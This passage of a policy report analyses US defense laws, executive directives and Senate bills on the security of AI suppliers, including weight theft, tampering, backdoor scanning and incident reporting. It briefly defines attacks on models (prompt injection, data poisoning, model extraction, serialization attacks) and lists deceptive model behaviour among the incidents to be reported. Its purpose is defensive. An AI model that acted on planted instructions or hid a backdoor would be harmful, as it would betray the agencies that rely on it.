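But no US body issues such a certificate for FedRAMP to recognize. CAISI has the most relevant experience but doesn't certify products. Frequent releases would also cause delays. If testing took eight weeks and the developer replaced its model every 24 weeks, agencies would either wait for the certificate or use each model without one for a third of its life. Developers could shorten the gap by giving the lab access before release, as they already do for CAISI.

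#### A developer attestation

A senior officer of the developer would sign an attestation stating how many organizations hold a copy of the weights, which of RAND's security levels the least protected copy meets, how the company screened its training data, and whether it knows of any theft. The provider would include the attestation in its FedRAMP package and update it when the answers changed.

This option is the cheapest and the most likely to produce information about theft at the developer. It gives agencies no independent evidence, but a false statement can have legal consequences. ProPublica reports that GSA refers credible evidence of materially false claims by cloud providers to investigators. The Justice Department has also charged a former Accenture employee with misleading the government about the security of a cloud platform; she has pleaded not guilty.

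Developers are more likely to give incomplete answers than false ones. Microsoft's security plan for GCC High left out its foreign engineers, and a general promise that a developer "protects its model weights" could leave out just as much. The questions would have to require claims that someone could later disprove, such as the number of people who can copy the weights.

The options work best together because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. An attestation is the only realistic source of information about theft, and FedRAMP could require providers to obtain one without waiting for NIST. Clearer FedRAMP controls would suit signature checks and attacks on the complete service. A certificate makes the most sense for backdoor searches, which are expensive and give the same result wherever the file is hosted. It should probably come last, because no lab could back up a certificate until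 scanners work on frontier models.

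## Defense laws, directives and bills on AI suppliers

Congress can order the Defense Department to ask more of its AI suppliers without waiting for NIST or FedRAMP, and it has started doing so. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, and four of its sections concern the security of AI models. The White House issued two directives on AI and national security in June 2026, and two senators introduced a bill on AI suppliers that September.

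The table shows whom each measure binds and which forms of compromise it covers. "Indirectly" means that only broad wording could cover the threat.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Tampering | Theft of weights | Hostile inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Defense Department | yes | yes | yes |
| Section 1513 | the department now, its AI contractors later | yes | yes | indirectly |
| Section 1533 | Defense Department | indirectly | indirectly | indirectly |
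| Section 6601 | National Security Agency | yes | yes | indirectly |
| June 2026 executive order | federal agencies | no | no | no |
| S. 5601 (a bill) | large AI contractors, if it passes | yes | yes | indirectly |

### A security policy for the department's own AI

In section 1512 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt one cybersecurity policy for all the AI the department uses. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must address model tampering, supply chain attacks, prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, model extraction and serialization attacks. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model, sometimes by training another model on its answers to many questions. In a serialization attack, someone hides a program in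 a model file, and the program runs when a server loads the file.

Section 1512's list doesn't include data poisoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places it there, but the statute puts it in section 1513. The difference probably has little practical effect, because doctored training data is a kind of supply chain attack.

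Section 1512 binds the department, not its suppliers, but it could still affect suppliers through the ATO. If the policy requires tests for prompt injection, the official who signs the ATO for the Air Force supply office's assistant will need the results, and the provider will have to produce them or lose the customer. Congress also asked for standards on testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems, which allows the department to require such tests.

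DISA could make the tests a condition of a provisional authorization. It released the current version of its cloud guide on June 30, two weeks after the policy was due, and the changes InfusionPoints describes don't include model tests. The policy can't change a FedRAMP certification, because GSA runs FedRAMP and section 1512 applies only to the Defense Department.

Congress also ordered a review of the department's existing AI security practices, with a report due to the two Armed Services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps in the department's defenses against threats specific to AI. It must also assess the risk from AI software that staff use without permission and from models built by companies in hostile countries. Identifying the gaps would involve much the same work as comparing the impact-level requirements with the three forms of compromise.

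### Security requirements for AI contractors

Section 1513 of the FY2026 NDAA could apply to a developer's own computers, which neither FedRAMP nor the impact levels clearly cover. It orders the Defense Department to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, then to write the framework into its procurement rules. The framework must address insider threats, data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) has the full text.

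The technology covered by Section 1513 includes the AI system itself and the components involved in developing and deploying it: source code, model weights, training data, the methods used to build the model, and the software used to test whether it is trustworthy. A weight store would therefore be covered because it holds part of the model. FedRAMP's Minimum Assessment Scope is instead based on the agency's data, so including a weight store can require arguing that it is "likely" to affect that data.

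The requirements must be proportional to the harm that would result if someone stole or tampered with the technology. The department must give priority to the most capable systems, and the strictest requirements for these must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, which include systems that support military operations. The impact levels don't demand that protection for a developer's research cluster today, because it holds no military data. Congress gave less attention to hostile inputs. It didn't list prompt injection, although the framework must cover "all relevant aspects of the security" of the department's AI, which includes prompt injection on any sensible reading.

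#### Which companies the rules would reach

The future rules apply to a "covered entity", meaning one that has a contract or other agreement with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI. A developer that deals directly with the department fits this definition. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a small news site that summarizes reporting by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon announced agreements with four frontier developers in 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

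The rules are harder to apply to hosted models. Suppose a cloud company has the contract for the Air Force supply office's assistant and runs a copy of another company's weights. The rules cover the cloud company because it hosts the model. The developer is exempt because it has no agreement with the department, even though its training data and its own copies of the weights count as covered technology.

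The department could close this gap by making contractors pass the requirements on to their suppliers, as it does with some other security clauses. Section 1513's broad definition of the technology supports this approach, since it would have little purpose if the company holding the training data were exempt. But Congress also wanted the rules "narrowly tailored" to the technology that each contractor develops, deploys, stores or hosts. A cloud company could therefore argue that it only hosts weights and has nothing to do with training. If the department accepts that argument, section 1513 would protect the hosted copy, which is already the best protected, but not the developer's copies.

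It is similarly unclear which versions of a model the department "acquires". It acquires the version its staff use, but the developer may also have dozens of checkpoints and research versions, and a thief who took a nearly finished checkpoint would have most of what makes the final model valuable. The department should specify in its rules whether these other versions count as components of the system it bought.

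#### Timing

Congress set only one deadline, June 16, 2026, for the department to update the congressional defense committees on its progress. It set none for the framework or the procurement rules.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's advice to contractors, compares section 1513 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's scheme for assessing contractors that handle certain kinds of regulated data. CMMC began with a provision in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, and the department finished the rules nearly six years later, in the autumn of 2025. At that pace, AI suppliers would face binding requirements in late 2031. The department may move faster because it can build on CMMC, but a developer that wants to resist the most capable governments by 2028 or 2029, as the SL5 Task Force hopes to make possible, can't wait for the requirements under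 section 1513.

Once in force, the rules would apply through contracts and would not change a service's FedRAMP certification or its provisional authorization from DISA. A service could hold a provisional authorization at IL5 while its provider failed to meet the AI rules. The contracting officer would then have a reason not to buy the service, but DISA's authorization would remain valid. The rules would not affect a civilian agency buying the same service under a FedRAMP certification.

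#### Cost and overlap

Congress anticipated two obvious complaints from contractors, that new requirements would be expensive and that they would overlap with existing ones. It told the department to weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development and deployment, to draw on NIST's publications, and, as far as feasible, to extend existing schemes such as CMMC instead of creating a new one.

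These reviews could still overlap considerably. A cloud company that hosts a model for the department might have to give as many as four reviewers proof of who can copy the weights: its FedRAMP assessor, DISA, whoever checks compliance with the AI framework, and, if its own networks hold regulated data, a CMMC assessor. If each wanted the same access log in a different format, the company would do the work four times, though repeating it would add no security. The department could avoid most of this duplication by accepting one assessor's finding for all four purposes.

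CMMC protects regulated government data on a contractor's systems, while section 1513 would protect the contractor's own product. Both use methods such as access control, but a company could pass a CMMC assessment without anyone looking at its training cluster. The claim that existing schemes already cover the problem is therefore weak for theft from the developer and stronger for theft of the hosted copy.

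Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small contractors. If compliance cost $300,000 a year, it would take 15 percent of a $2 million annual contract but only 0.15 percent of a $200 million one. Crowell & Moring note that many contractors were unprepared for CMMC despite the long run-up. In its summary of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposes grants to help small businesses and newcomers to defense work pay for CMMC certification, which acknowledges the burden on them. The best approach under section 1513 would be to put the heaviest duties on the few companies that train frontier models, which Congress's instruction to prioritize the most capable systems allows.

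Supporters argue that procurement rules would change the market as well as the department. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* claims that section 1513 gives vendors an incentive to design for security from the start and sets baseline protections against model theft and poisoned training data. The group lobbied for the section, so it has reason to judge it favorably, and the baseline won't exist until the department writes it. Lawfare, a national security law publication, also considers the link to contracts notable, since the standards would become requirements in all relevant procurements.

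### A team to assess models

Section 1533 creates a cross-functional team to write one framework for assessing the department's AI models. The chief digital and AI officer leads the team, whose members come from the military services, the combatant commands and other offices. The department had to establish the team by June 1, 2026, and the team must finish the framework by June 1, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025).

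Congress listed what the framework must contain, including:

- standards for a model's performance
- documentation of how the developer built the model
- procedures for testing models, and how long a validation lasts
- security requirements, among them FedRAMP
- a way to use assessments by other agencies

The documentation requirement could help with tampering if the team interprets it to include where training data came from and how the developer screened it. The department would then hold records that FedRAMP doesn't require at any class. Under a looser interpretation, developers could submit little more than marketing material. The testing procedures could include attacks with hostile inputs, but Congress left their content to the team.

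The last item on the list may be the most useful. Section 1533 would give the department a procedure, which FedRAMP lacks, for counting CAISI's test results toward its own requirements. A thorough test of one model version could then serve every component that uses it.

This framework uses FedRAMP as one input, so section 1533 would not change what a FedRAMP certification means. A component would have both the certification and a separate judgment of the model. The framework applies to the department's own decisions, and it would affect suppliers when the department asked them for documents and test access.

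The department must also use the framework to assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year in the department, supports military or administrative work, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil, with well over a million users, meets the first two conditions, and it very probably meets the third because it handles CUI at IL5. Its suppliers replace their models every few months, so an assessment completed in late 2027 could be out of date by the following spring unless the team sets a short validation period or requires a new test with each version.

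Congress also gave the team the purpose of helping the department develop and buy models quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1521 of the same act sets mandatory timelines for officials deciding on ATOs for cloud services. An official facing a deadline is less likely to wait for a backdoor scan that no rule requires. If the timelines take effect before the model tests exist, officials will approve services on the current evidence.

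The act also addresses one kind of tampering risk without testing. Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and companies linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterintelligence. A ban by origin is easy to enforce and removes suppliers whose governments might order them to plant a backdoor, but it doesn't stop an outsider from poisoning an American developer's training data.

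### Guidance from the National Security Agency

Section 6601 addresses theft from AI developers more directly than anything else in the act. It requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects classified government networks and spies on foreign ones, to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile governments. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the director must identify the parts of the supply chain and the development process that would help a hostile government if it gained access to them. That description fits training clusters, weight stores and collections of training data.

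The NSA is itself one of the strongest attackers, so it knows how they work and could give better advice than a developer could write alone. That would help with a problem that Gekker and colleagues' interviewees consider too large for a single company. The agency's AI Security Center is responsible for this advice, and Lawfare notes that the previous year's act gave the center its legal basis.

But no company has to follow the guidance. The director may work only with companies that volunteer, although the act lets the agency offer them computing resources. Congress set no deadline, and the NSA may publish the guidance at a classified level, where an ordinary FedRAMP assessor couldn't read it. The guidance would affect an approval only if DISA or FedRAMP adopted it, or if the department used it to develop the section 1513 framework. The second is most likely, since the guidance and the framework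 concern the same threats and the framework needs content.

### The 2026 deadlines

Four of the act's dates on AI security fell in 2026, and more follow.

| Date | What the department owed or owes |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Assessment team in place (section 1533) |
| June 16, 2026 | Department-wide AI security policy (section 1512) |
| June 16, 2026 | Progress update on the supplier framework (section 1513) |
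| August 31, 2026 | Report on AI security practices and gaps (section 1512) |
| January 1, 2027 | Lead offices for AI applications (section 1533) |
| June 1, 2027 | Model assessment framework (section 1533) |
| January 1, 2028 | Assessments of major AI systems (section 1533) |

It is unclear whether the department met the 2026 dates. Congress required it to send the progress update and the report to congressional committees and to brief them on the team, but didn't require it to publish any of these or the security policy. The lack of public information is therefore weak evidence either way.

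On October 7, Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Pentagon to find out from frontier developers what counterintelligence measures they had, which assets they considered most sensitive and how they controlled employees' access, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. His request is a hint that the department had not already collected this information under section 1513. He also asked which Pentagon offices were responsible for insider threats at AI companies. Around the same time, Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, complained that the Pentagon was moving toward powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place". Both senators were promoting a bill, so their dissatisfaction isn't neutral evidence of the section's results.

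### The June 2026 directives

#### The executive order on frontier models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Mondaq's legal newsletter *AI* (2026) reports that the arrangement covers models that meet classified thresholds for cyber capability, and that access can last up to 30 days before a broader release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The final order rules out any mandatory license or preclearance.

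The examination is meant to measure how much a model could help someone attack computer networks, which is a different danger from the three forms of compromise. A model with a backdoor might have ordinary hacking skills, so a test of those skills would reveal nothing unusual. The examination also would not show whether a thief already has the weights. It might reveal some information about jailbreaks if testers had to get around a model's safeguards to measure what it can do.

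Early access could still help the government detect tampering if developers let it examine the model weights, since thirty days is long enough to run a backdoor scanner. The order doesn't require developers to allow this, and participation doesn't affect FedRAMP certification or impact levels.

The order also directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow. Mondaq expects these to introduce new technical requirements into government solicitations. The directives are meant to speed up cybersecurity improvements and widen access to AI-enabled defensive tools, so they could affect the servers a model runs on without adding any check of the model itself.

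Some lawmakers and advocates want the examination to be mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10. Before releasing a covered model, and again after substantially modifying it, a developer would have to let the NSA examine it and explain how the company had trained it and tested its safety. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a developer could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

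The bill would bind developers whether or not they sell to the government, which FedRAMP can't do. But its reviews would check whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so, like the order, it doesn't cover tampering. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a lighter version in May. According to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*, developers would have to pass a review of similar capabilities to be eligible for government contracts, and CAISI would lead the work on the requirements.

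#### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI rapidly. Such a memorandum binds the agencies it addresses and affects companies only through the contracts those agencies sign.

Mondaq reports that the memorandum has provisions on vendor control and contract accountability that may affect defense contractors. Limits on vendor control could help against tampering if they restrict a supplier's power to change a model after the department has accepted it. Such a rule would cover deliberate changes by the supplier or by anyone who had broken into its systems, provided the department kept a verified copy and tested updates before accepting them. It wouldn't help with a backdoor that was already in the model when the department accepted it.

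The provisions might equally concern a supplier's power to restrict how the military uses its model, the subject of the department's continuing dispute with Anthropic. In that case they would have little to do with security against outsiders. The memorandum's clearest effect on impact-level approvals is pressure to move quickly, which would work against adding any new test of a model.

### S. 5601

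Banks and Gillibrand introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, S. 5601, on September 29. It would use the Defense Department's purchasing power to make large AI suppliers disclose how they protect their models.

The Vanguard USA would cover companies that have, or are seeking, Defense Department contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. A company must also either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, counting spending by affiliated companies, or use a model from a company that did. A cloud company or integrator that builds on a frontier developer's model would therefore be covered if its defense contracts were large enough, but a small firm using the same model under a $5 million contract would not.

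The 2025 agreements were each worth up to $200 million, but a developer might have received much less. Which companies met the reporting threshold would depend on whether the department counted that ceiling or the money actually committed.

Covered contractors would have to report their measures for:

- vetting staff and limiting insider threats
- controlling access
- securing their supply chain
- preventing theft of, or tampering with, models and weights

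Under the bill, contractors would submit this with any bid and recertify it at least every 90 days, whereas FedRAMP's independent assessments typically recur once a year. Contractors would also have to report known or suspected material incidents that affect a model's security, including theft, sabotage and manipulation. They would have 72 hours to notify the department of anything that presents an acute national security risk.

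The incident duty would close the largest gap in the current reporting rules, which don't cover theft from a developer's research cluster. A covered developer would have to tell the Defense Department even if it only suspected such a theft. The benefits office that uses the same model would not hear about it unless the department passed on the warning.

The bill would require contractors to describe their protections but wouldn't set a minimum, and its guidance on insider threats would be voluntary. A developer that reported that 400 employees could copy its weights would comply as fully as one that reported 40. The department could still compare the reports and choose the more careful company or demand improvements before signing a contract. The reports would be the supplier's own statements, much like a developer attestation, except that the law would require them.

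When a cloud company hosts the model, who must report would depend on regulations that the Secretary of Defense would have 180 days to write. A cloud company with $100 million in contracts would have to report on its own protections. If the regulations required nothing more, the developer that trained the model would not have to report unless it had large contracts of its own.

S. 5601 would not change a FedRAMP certification or an impact level. If the department shared the reports internally, an official deciding on an ATO could use them to get a recent account of how the developer protects its own copies of the model, which no current package contains.

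The bill has no legal force. The Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee, and it will expire if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The quickest way to enact the proposal is to include it in the next defense act.

### The fiscal year 2027 defense act

Lawmakers have raised several related ideas in the debate over the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Some come from Gillibrand's earlier bill, S. 4656, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which also led to the notification system in S. 5601. Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reported in June that she planned to offer parts of S. 4656 as amendments to the Senate's version of the NDAA.

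S. 4656 is broader than S. 5601 in one respect. In the text published on GovInfo, the government's publishing service, a covered contractor is any company that develops or provides a frontier model to the department, under contracts that include training, fine-tuning and hosting. Small Wars Journal lists the incidents such a company would have to report: theft of model weights, poisoned training data, supply chain compromise, and worrying model behavior, such as deception or unexpected skill at cyberattacks. A developer that discovered 250 doctored documents in its training data would clearly have to report them, whereas under S. 5601 it might first have to decide whether the discovery was a material incident.

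Separately, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a program to report, track, analyze and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the program the first of its kind and says it would protect people who make disclosures, but finds other details vague. The program would probably collect more about failures in the department's own use of AI, including successful prompt injections, than about thefts at a developer.

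The closest match to S. 5601's guidance provisions is an amendment that Rep. Jackson of Texas offered in June. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the department issue guidance to AI contractors on insider threats and espionage, covering staff vetting, access controls, monitoring, and the models and training infrastructure that need the most protection. It would apply to contractors that develop, maintain or operate AI for the department, regardless of contract value. The amendment explicitly would not require contractors to adopt the guidance, and it includes no duty to report incidents. On its own, it would give developers advice much like what the NSA must already write under section 6601.

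In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks discusses stronger, bipartisan language in the defense act that would require AI companies with government contracts to report potential insider threats. That requirement would be much closer to S. 5601, depending on whether "insider threats" included thefts that had already happened and whether the companies also had to describe how they protect weights.

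The Senate committee's summary of its bill lists security standards for AI agents, a common approach to the Risk Management Framework across the military services, and a single place to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and AI. The agent standards could help most against hostile inputs, because agents can act on planted instructions. A common approach to the framework would make it easier to apply any new model check the same way across the services, so that Army and Navy offices wouldn't have to negotiate separately with the same supplier.

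None of these proposals was law by mid-November. The Senate committee reported its bill, S. 4784, on June 15 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026), and on July 23 senators withdrew a motion to begin debating it (BillTrack50, 2026). After the midterm elections, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final act, with Democrats due to take control of both in January (The Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). The biggest dispute was over total defense spending. Sen. Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, told Defense Daily that he expected the act and the defense spending bill to be settled at the same time (*Kaine*), so any reporting duty for AI suppliers may have to wait for an agreement on the size of the military budget.
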